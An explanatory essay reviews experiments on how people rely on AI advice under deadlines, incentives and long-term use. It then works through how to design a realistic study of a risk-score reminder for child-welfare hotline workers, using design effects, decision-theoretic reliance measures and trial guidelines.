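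Pay had a clearer effect when people could choose whether to consult the AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the AI was usually wrong. When accuracy earned nothing, people with access to the AI answered more questions than people without it, but were right only 9.2 percent of the time, compared with 27.5 percent for those without it. When accuracy earned money, people sought the AI's advice less, said "I don't know" somewhat more often and gave more accurate answers, though access to the AI still made them less willing to say they didn't know.

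Most reliance experiments show the AI's advice to everyone and require an answer, so they could not detect whether a decision's consequences change how often professionals consult an AI or postpone deciding. In practice, a doctor can often order another test or ask a colleague instead. If consequences mainly affect these choices, the experiments will miss much of their influence.

Losing money is also different from being responsible for someone else. Haduong and Smith describe a 2023 survey of business managers by Gazit and colleagues, in which responsibility led to less appropriate reliance on AI. But the managers only said what they would do. Responsibility could plausibly make people more careful or more defensive, and there is little direct evidence about which effect is stronger.

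The effort of disagreeing with the AI is easier to reproduce in an experiment. In most studies, rejecting advice takes one click. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Similarly, Allegheny hotline workers tended slightly to follow wrong scores when rejecting them required a supervisor's approval.

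### Deadlines

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested how deadlines affected lay participants who played doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules for choosing a medicine. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable but less suitable one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time and each of the other two kinds 20 percent of the time, for an average score of 0.70.

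In the main experiment, 316 people treated as many aliens as they could in 20 minutes. Some saw a countdown of the time left and a second timer that recommended taking no more than a minute per alien. Others saw no timers. These are the average results for three of the four kinds of support:

| Support | Score without timers | Score with timers | Over-reliance without timers | Over-reliance with timers |
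|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | n/a | n/a |
| AI advice shown at once | 0.77 | 0.74 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first, then AI advice | 0.79 | 0.76 | 36% | 44% |

(The fourth group saw a random mixture of the three. Over-reliance includes accepting a medicine that was acceptable but not the best.)

When advice appeared immediately, AI helped people more under time pressure, even though they followed more of its mistakes. Timers raised over-reliance by 18 percentage points, but they lowered scores by 0.15 for people without AI and by 0.03 for people who saw advice immediately. The rise in over-reliance is not enough to show that AI is especially dangerous in an emergency department.

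The deadline also changed how the two interfaces compared. Without timers, accuracy, speed and over-reliance were similar whether people saw the advice at once or gave their own answer first. With timers, people who saw the advice at once took 41 seconds per alien instead of 55 and were about as accurate, but over-relied more. A designer who tested only without a deadline would have had little reason to prefer either interface. A busy department might reasonably choose the faster one, unless the extra mistakes from over-reliance are serious.

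The effect of time pressure on reliance also depends on when people run short of time. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Cao and colleagues, who found that cutting the time for a final decision after the advice appeared usually reduced reliance. This is probably because people in a hurry settle for the answer they already have, which is their own if they answered before seeing the advice and the AI's if the advice came first. A laboratory study that uses the two-step procedure could therefore wrongly predict that time pressure reduces reliance in a workplace where the score appears as soon as a file opens.

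The hotel-review experiment suggests that deadlines can make people worse at using AI advice, not just more likely to follow it. Under the 30-second rule, people took about 20 seconds per review, 10 fewer than under the other rules. Haduong and Smith think that anxious participants leaned on the AI. But among people who saw AI-written explanations, those under the deadline were significantly less likely both to resist wrong advice and to accept right advice. If they had simply followed the AI more, they would have accepted right advice more often.

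An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people, alternated five-minute shifts with and without timers. The researchers found no significant rise in over-reliance, apparently because people who had worked under a timer kept hurrying after it disappeared. This habit could hide part of the effect of time pressure in any study that has the same people work with and without it, including the one by Haduong and Smith. If the habit lasts longer than an experiment, professionals who have worked in a hurry for years may also hurry in a study, however much time the researchers allow.

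Swaroop and colleagues caution that everything needed to solve the puzzles was on the screen, so prior knowledge didn't help. An emergency doctor may recognise a pattern in seconds where a lay participant has to work through the rules one by one. The same deadline would then put much less pressure on the doctor and might raise over-reliance by much less than 18 points.

### Months of use

Wang and Baiocchi point out that a tool's immediate effect and the effect of getting used to it can go in opposite directions. A tool may make decisions worse at first and then help once people learn how to use it, in which case a hospital should train its doctors on realistic cases before they use it with patients. Or a tool may help at first and then lose its benefit because people stop questioning it or get tired of its alerts and ignore them. An experiment lasting one afternoon would miss the later change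 and support the wrong decision in both cases.

Longer trials can also produce the wrong answer if they randomise each decision separately. Suppose a doctor who has never seen an AI's advice would agree with it in 60 percent of cases. Seeing the advice for the first time adds 10 percentage points, and getting used to seeing it on every case adds another 20. With the AI always on, agreement will eventually reach 90 percent.

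If a trial shows the advice in a random half of cases, the doctor in a simple version of Wang and Baiocchi's model develops only half the habit and agrees with the AI in 80 percent of the cases where advice is shown. The measured effect of the AI is therefore 20 percentage points, but showing the advice in every case would add 30.

The Dane County trial randomised cases in this way. According to Wang and Baiocchi, Imai and colleagues found no sign that the judge's earlier cases affected later decisions, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect an effect. The Colorado trial of child-welfare scores likewise gave teams scores for only half of the families. Both studies may accurately measure the effects of occasional use of a tool but understate the effects of daily use.

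Wang and Baiocchi offer a way to measure these effects but no evidence of their size. The first few uses of a system may matter more than later ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that early experiences with a system strongly influence later behaviour, and Swaroop and colleagues made their AI's first two recommendations correct for this reason. A professional whose first alert is wrong may start out much more sceptical than those participants did.

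### Careless answers and answers from chatbots

Professionals normally read the cases they work on, but researchers can't assume that online participants do. Participants who don't read can make a sample look more trusting or more sceptical of AI. Suppose 70 percent of participants are attentive, and they accept 40 percent of wrong advice (over-reliance) and reject 20 percent of right advice (under-reliance). If the other 30 percent accept everything to finish quickly, over-reliance in the whole sample will be 58 percent. If they instead choose at random between two answers, over-reliance will be 43 percent and under-reliance will rise to 29 percent.

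Researchers usually try to exclude careless participants, but this also changes the sample in other ways. In the alien experiments, about a fifth of the people who signed up failed the practice questions. Excluding them presumably removed careless participants, but also people who found the puzzles hard and might have needed the AI most.

Some participants may now get their answers from a chatbot. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes a five-minute survey that researchers ran separately on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, with the same entry requirements. Their checks flagged 8 percent of 50 Prolific participants for using a language model, compared with 83.7 percent of 49 Mechanical Turk participants. About 41 percent of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean they were coordinating or one person was answering several times.

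The gap between the platforms is too large to be due to chance, though the samples are small and an automated check can wrongly flag an honest answer. People may also be less inclined to use a chatbot for a task that needs only a few clicks than for one that requires writing.

Most of the well-known experiments on house prices, nutrition and reoffending probably did not have this problem, because they took place before chatbots were widely available. It is a bigger concern for recent studies on Mechanical Turk, such as the 2025 experiment with Dutch house prices, although there is no direct evidence that its participants used chatbots. If they did, a first estimate that seemed independent could have come from a second AI, and a participant who rejected the advice on the screen might just have preferred the chatbot's advice.

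## How can a reliance study be brought closer to real decision support?

Suppose a county plans to give its hotline workers a risk score based on each family's records, and is considering an on-screen reminder that the score leaves out what the caller said. A researcher already has a house-price experiment that could test such a reminder. In it, 300 crowd workers each price 40 houses with an AI's help, and half of them see a note listing the facts the AI doesn't have.

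Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, would call this a human-grounded evaluation, because real people do a simplified task. The county needs something closer to an application-grounded evaluation, in which the people who do the job carry out the real task. (They also describe functionally grounded evaluation, which involves no participants. Researchers instead score an explanation by a formula, for example by how few facts it uses.)

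Here is what the researcher would have to change, and the main cost of each change:

| Part of the study | House-price experiment | Hotline study | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Estimate a price | Investigate, close the case or ask a supervisor | The county must decide how bad each mistake is |
| Cases | Houses chosen to suit the test | A random sample of past reports | Confidential files, and few rare cases |
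| Information the AI lacks | A few facts in a table | What the caller said | Less control over what people know |
| Model | Built or simulated for the experiment | The county's own | No control over when it is wrong |
| Order of work | Own answer, then advice | The order planned for the hotline | Perhaps no first answer to compare |
| Participants | 300 crowd workers | 30 hotline workers | Much less precise results |
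| Outcome | Recorded sale price | Several imperfect measures | No single accuracy figure |

### The decision and the cost of mistakes

A hotline worker chooses among a few actions, unlike someone estimating a price, who can be wrong by any amount. The researcher also has to tell participants how bad each mistake would be, because the risk at which a worker should act depends on this, as it does with blood clots. Otherwise, some participants will worry less than the county does about missing a child in danger and will close more high-scoring cases. The researcher may then mistake this difference in values for under-reliance on the score.

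Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that researchers can conclude that people decided badly only if the participants had enough information to work out the best decision. At a minimum, participants need to know:

- which actions they can take, and which outcomes are possible
- how the researchers will score each combination of action and outcome
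- enough about how the advice and other facts relate to the outcome to estimate how likely each outcome is.

The researchers should then compare participants with the best score anyone could expect from that information, which is usually well short of perfect. Hullman and colleagues describe an imaginary study about booking flights. Participants gain $0.50 for booking a flight that leaves on time and lose $1 for booking one that is delayed. If they don't book, they lose $0.50 when the flight is on time and gain $0.80 when it is delayed. With these payments, booking is the better choice when the chance of a delay is below about 36 percent. Someone who books a flight with a 20 percent chance of delay has made a good decision, even if the flight leaves late.

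Few experiments meet this standard. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of decisions made with AI, and their criteria applied to 39. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 7 gave every group of participants enough information to identify the best decision, and another 3 did so for some groups. Only 7 of the 39 scored answers by the rule they had used to reward participants.

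The standard applies to claims that people decided badly. A researcher who only wants to know whether a reminder changes what workers do doesn't need to meet it. Meeting it also has a drawback, because workers who follow the county's stated weighting of mistakes don't show how they would weigh them themselves.

An experiment on fraud shows how much costs and available actions can matter. Jesus and colleagues had asked three professional fraud analysts to accept or reject online purchases, half of which were fraudulent, and found that the analysts were more accurate when they saw an explanation of a model's fraud score than with the score alone.

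Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, brought back the same analysts and made the task more like their job. About 15 percent of purchases were now fraudulent, as in the company's real data. Analysts could also escalate a purchase to a senior colleague. The researchers measured lost revenue as well as accuracy, estimating that the shop lost $80 when an analyst blocked a genuine $100 order and $300 when an analyst approved a fraudulent one. The results for 500 purchases under each condition were:

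| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| Details, score and a real explanation (three kinds) | 80.9–83.2% | 9.7–11.6% | 58–67 |
| Details, score and an "explanation" made of random facts | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |

This time, the explanations did not significantly improve accuracy or revenue, and they slowed the analysts down. The analysts were most accurate with the kind of explanation that also had the largest loss, though that could be chance. As with violent rearrests, accuracy alone was misleading. Approving every purchase would have been about 85 percent accurate, which is better than the analysts did under any condition, but it would have lost about 13 percent of revenue if fraudulent and genuine orders were worth the same on average.

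Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change overturned the earlier result. They still had only three analysts, who worked through the conditions in sequence, with the explanations last, so practice may account for some of the differences.

### Which reports to include

In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) chose the houses for their experiment so that the facts missing from the model would raise the predicted price of half of them and lower it for the other half. This stopped participants from succeeding with a simple rule such as always predicting a higher price than the model. The balance suits a test of whether people can use the missing facts, but real cases may not be balanced this way.

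To follow Brunswik's principle of representative design, the researcher would draw reports at random from the hotline's past calls and give each worker a different sample, so that the result doesn't depend on one set of 40. The drawback is that rare situations stay rare in the samples. If one report in 50 involves a child in immediate danger, many workers will see none.

Confidentiality also limits who can take part in a study that uses real cases. The county might let its own staff read real files for research, but it could hardly show them to crowd workers. Composite cases like those in the Catalan experiment avoid this problem but can break the natural links between facts.

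### Giving people something the AI doesn't have

Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams*, tested whether people can improve on a model's price estimates if they know something it doesn't. Their AI priced 15 Californian houses from five facts, such as location and floor area. All participants saw these facts, and about half also saw a picture of the house. They estimated the price, saw the AI's prediction and then gave a final answer. The average errors were:

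| Who estimates | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Person with AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |

With the photograph, people and the AI together did significantly better than either alone, but without it they did not significantly improve on the AI. Some other experiments with lay participants may therefore have failed to reach complementary performance because researchers left out useful information. However, Hemmer and colleagues excluded 19 of their 120 participants, some as statistical outliers, which may have made people look more accurate than they were.

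The photograph reduced people's error by about $51,000 when they worked alone but by only $12,000 when they had the AI's help. Some of this difference is expected, because the AI had left less error to correct. People may also have used the photograph less once they saw a prediction, as radiologists did with clinical history.

Holstein and colleagues tested a reminder almost identical to the one the county is considering. Their 664 participants saw eight facts about each house, but the model used only five, leaving out the type of heating, the number of full bathrooms and a rating of the materials and finish. One group got no reminder, another read once, at the start, which facts the model lacked, and a third read the same notice and also saw those facts highlighted for every house. Everyone practised on 12 houses with feedback before pricing 12 more without it.

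All three groups beat the model, by about $17,800 per house on average. Participants with more experience of browsing homes tended to rely less on the model, but the constant reminders led them to combine its prediction with the facts it lacked. Neither kind of reminder significantly improved accuracy overall, and the single reminder at the start increased errors among less experienced participants.

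A reminder might help hotline workers more than it helped the participants in this task, so this result alone may be a poor reason for the researcher to advise the county against one. The participants hardly needed reminding. They had only eight facts to consider and feedback to learn from, and 80 percent of them mentioned using at least one of the facts the model lacked. A hotline worker may have hundreds of records to look through and rarely learns how a case turned out. Holstein and colleagues also cite interviews in which hotline workers were unsure what information their model had.

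In the hotline study, the missing information would be the call itself. Recordings would be the most realistic, but the callers never agreed to take part in research, and a voice can identify a family. Actors could read altered transcripts, but this would cost more and might lose the hesitation or anger that a worker would notice. Researchers also could not calculate how much a caller's tone of voice would improve a model's accuracy. Holstein and colleagues could calculate that the rating of materials would have made their model 6.2 percentage points more accurate, compared with 0.8 points for the type of heating.

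### The real model and the order of work

The county's own model should score each family from the records as they stood on the day of the call. Its mistakes will then occur in the same kinds of cases as in real use, which may also be the ones workers find hard. But the researcher can't choose those mistakes. If the score is badly wrong for one report in ten, a worker who judges 40 reports will see only about four badly wrong scores.

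She could deliberately include more, but would then have to tell the workers. Hullman and colleagues found that some experiments gave participants misleading information about the AI. Most often, the researchers quoted the model's accuracy on its test data but showed participants cases where its accuracy was different. A worker told that a score is right 90 percent of the time will appear to over-rely on it if it is right only 60 percent of the time in the study.

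The study should also show the score at the same point in the task as the hotline would. If the county plans to show it as soon as the file opens, the researcher can't ask workers for an answer before they see the score without changing the task. She can instead give some workers no score and compare the groups, as Green and Chen did with pretrial predictions. This measures the score's average effect, but can't show which individual decisions it changed.

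*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends making the screens identical apart from the AI's assistance, with a placeholder where the assistance would be. For the reminder, the comparison group could see an irrelevant note of the same length. Otherwise, workers might slow down only because they have more to read, and the researcher would wrongly credit the reminder's content.

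### Why studies of experts are often inconclusive

Suppose 30 hotline workers judge 40 reports each. This produces 1,200 judgments, but they don't contain as much information as 1,200 judgments from different people, because a cautious worker tends to be cautious every time. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of judgments per person, and ρ (the intraclass correlation) is the share of the variation in judgments that comes from consistent differences between people. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.1, or 4.9. Dividing 1,200 by 4.9 leaves about 245 effective judgments. The last column below gives the 95 percent margin of error for a rate near 50 percent:

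| Study | Judgments | Effective judgments | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 workers, 40 reports each | 1,200 | 245 | ±6 points |
| 30 workers, 400 reports each | 12,000 | 293 | ±6 points |
| 60 workers, 40 reports each | 2,400 | 490 | ±4 points |
| 300 crowd workers, 40 reports each | 12,000 | 2,450 | ±2 points |

Giving each worker ten times as many reports barely increases the effective sample. Doubling the number of workers doubles it, but a county may employ only 30.

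Testing the reminder is harder than measuring a single rate. If 15 workers see it and 15 don't, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 13 percentage points. For over-reliance, only the four or so reports with wrong scores count, and the margin grows to about 20 points. A reminder that cut over-reliance from 60 to 45 percent would be a large improvement, but the effect would probably not be statistically significant in this study. Wide margins of error also help explain why the studies of Viennese valuers and Catalan justice professionals were so inconclusive. An inconclusive result from a few experts is not evidence that a laboratory finding fails to transfer.

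The researcher would need even more people to test directly whether the reminder affects hotline workers differently from crowd workers. The 2026 guidelines estimate that testing a difference between effects takes about four times the sample needed to test one main effect.

She could have every worker judge some reports with the reminder and some without, which removes much of the variation between people. But workers who have seen the reminder may still remember it when it is gone. As another compromise, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest giving experts a simpler or partial version of the task, which takes less time, so more of them may be willing to take part.

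The formula also ignores variation between reports. If all 300 crowd workers judged the same 40 reports, the figure of 2,450 would exaggerate how much the study reveals about reports in general.

### What counts as a good decision

The researcher also needs to check whether the outcome she records is a reasonable substitute for harm. Guerdan and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One is the "Oracle Test", which Chouldechova and colleagues proposed. The researcher imagines that the model predicts its outcome perfectly and asks what concerns would remain. A model that predicted foster care perfectly would still miss children whose suffering nobody reported. The other is to test whether a model trained to predict one outcome also predicts related ones. If a model predicts foster care well but not hospital visits for injuries, foster care may be a poor measure of harm.

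For past reports, she could also ask a panel of experienced workers to read the whole file and agree on what the hotline should have done. This takes a lot of staff time. It also makes the panel's opinion the standard, so a worker who notices something the panel missed will be marked wrong.

Once a researcher has an accepted answer for each case, she can do better than counting how often people follow wrong advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person adopts the AI's answer. It then compares the person's results with a baseline and a benchmark. The baseline is the result of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is better overall. The benchmark is the best expected result for someone who uses all the available information to choose between the person's answer and the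 AI's in each case.

Suppose a worker and the model disagree on 100 yes/no cases. In the 60 where the call was routine, the model is right 80 percent of the time. In the 40 where the caller gave unusual details, it is right 30 percent of the time. The results of different strategies are:

| How the worker settles disagreements | Follows the model | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the model (baseline) | 100% | 60 |
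| Follows it on routine calls only (benchmark) | 60% | 76 |
| Follows it 60% of the time, at random | 60% | 52 |
| Follows it on all routine calls and half of the others | 80% | 68 |

The worker in the third row relies on the model exactly as often as the ideal worker but gets 24 fewer answers right because she follows it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss. The worker in the last row follows the model 80 percent of the time and chooses those cases as well as anyone could, but she gets 8 fewer answers right than the ideal worker because she follows it too often, which is reliance loss. A reminder about what the model lacks might reduce discrimination loss, while a general warning to trust the model less would address only reliance loss.

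Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions, so the experiment was a poor test of complementary performance. In another, on law-school admission questions, participants followed the AI too often, but this accounted for very little of their loss, which came mainly from failing to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

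The third was the rearrest experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, who had found similar accuracy whether people saw the model's estimate immediately or only after giving their own answer. But those who answered first did better relative to what was achievable in their group.

A researcher can estimate the baseline and benchmark from a small pilot before recruiting experts. If the two are close, she should change the task first. But the benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, and the method also requires people to answer before they see the advice.

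### From a lay experiment to a live trial

No single study can meet all of these requirements, so it makes sense to run several, each of which answers a different question:

| Stage | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lay experiment | Can a reminder change how people combine a score with other facts? | Whether trained workers respond in the same way |
| Expert vignettes | Does it change how hotline workers judge past reports? | Whether they would do the same with real families and a full workload |
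| Silent trial | How well does the model work on current calls, and how often do workers already agree with it? | How workers respond when they see the score |
| Randomised deployment | Does the reminder change decisions and what happens to children? | Whether it would work in another agency |

In a silent trial, the software scores live calls but nobody at the hotline sees the results. The trial can reveal problems such as missing data before a faulty score influences anyone. It also shows how often workers' decisions match the score when they haven't seen it, which was about 70 percent of the time in Dane County. The county must decide in advance what to do if a worker closes a case and the hidden score suggests that the child is in danger.

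An idea shouldn't have to succeed at each step in the sequence to reach the next. Holstein and colleagues found no overall gain in accuracy from their reminders, but a county that rejected reminders for that reason might lose something useful to its own workers.

If the county randomised individual calls in a live trial, the reminder's effect could carry over to calls without it, as may have happened with the printouts in Dane County. The 2026 guidelines suggest randomising whole groups when effects can spread this way, but that reduces the effective sample size. If 20 teams handled 500 calls each and ρ were only 0.02, the design effect would be about 11, so the 10,000 calls would give about as much information as 910 independent calls.

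Several of the other guidelines would affect the county's trial:

- Researchers should record whether workers actually use the tool. The main analysis should still compare everyone assigned to have it with everyone assigned not to, because workers who choose to use a tool may differ from those who don't.
- They should decide in advance which harms to look for, including complacency and loss of skill.
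- They should generally require a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI. By this standard, the main result of the Colorado child-welfare trial (p = 0.046) falls short, although the guidelines allow a looser threshold for very large pre-registered studies.
- They should state each finding together with its population, comparison and period. "The reminder improves decisions" would become a claim about hotline workers in one county, compared with colleagues who saw only the score, over six months.

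The guidelines are demanding, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them produces better research. A county with 30 hotline workers probably couldn't meet the stricter p-value threshold on its own. It would have to join with other counties or accept weaker evidence.

### When a simple task is better

Making a study more realistic usually makes its results harder to explain. If the reminder fails in the live trial, the workers may not have read it, may have already known what the score left out, or may have been too busy to act on it. Amarasinghe and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they changed the fraud rate, the available actions and the measure of success together. Testing each change separately would take several more experiments, which is feasible with crowd workers but hardly with three analysts.

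Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend simple tasks for general questions, such as which explanations people understand best when they have very little time. An abstract task lets researchers keep everything else constant, but it still has to preserve what matters about the real task. Doshi-Velez and Kim also hypothesize that applications with similar time limits and similarly experienced users may need similar explanations, even if their subjects differ. For example, preventing medical errors at the bedside and moderating social media posts both involve quick decisions about individual cases.

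The researcher could therefore keep her house-price experiment but use it to test when a reminder works. She could show some participants eight facts about each house and others 80, with and without the reminder. Holstein and colleagues suspect that people are more likely to overlook what a model lacks when they have more to read. If the reminder helped only participants shown 80 facts, that would support this explanation and give the county a reason to test the reminder with its own workers.
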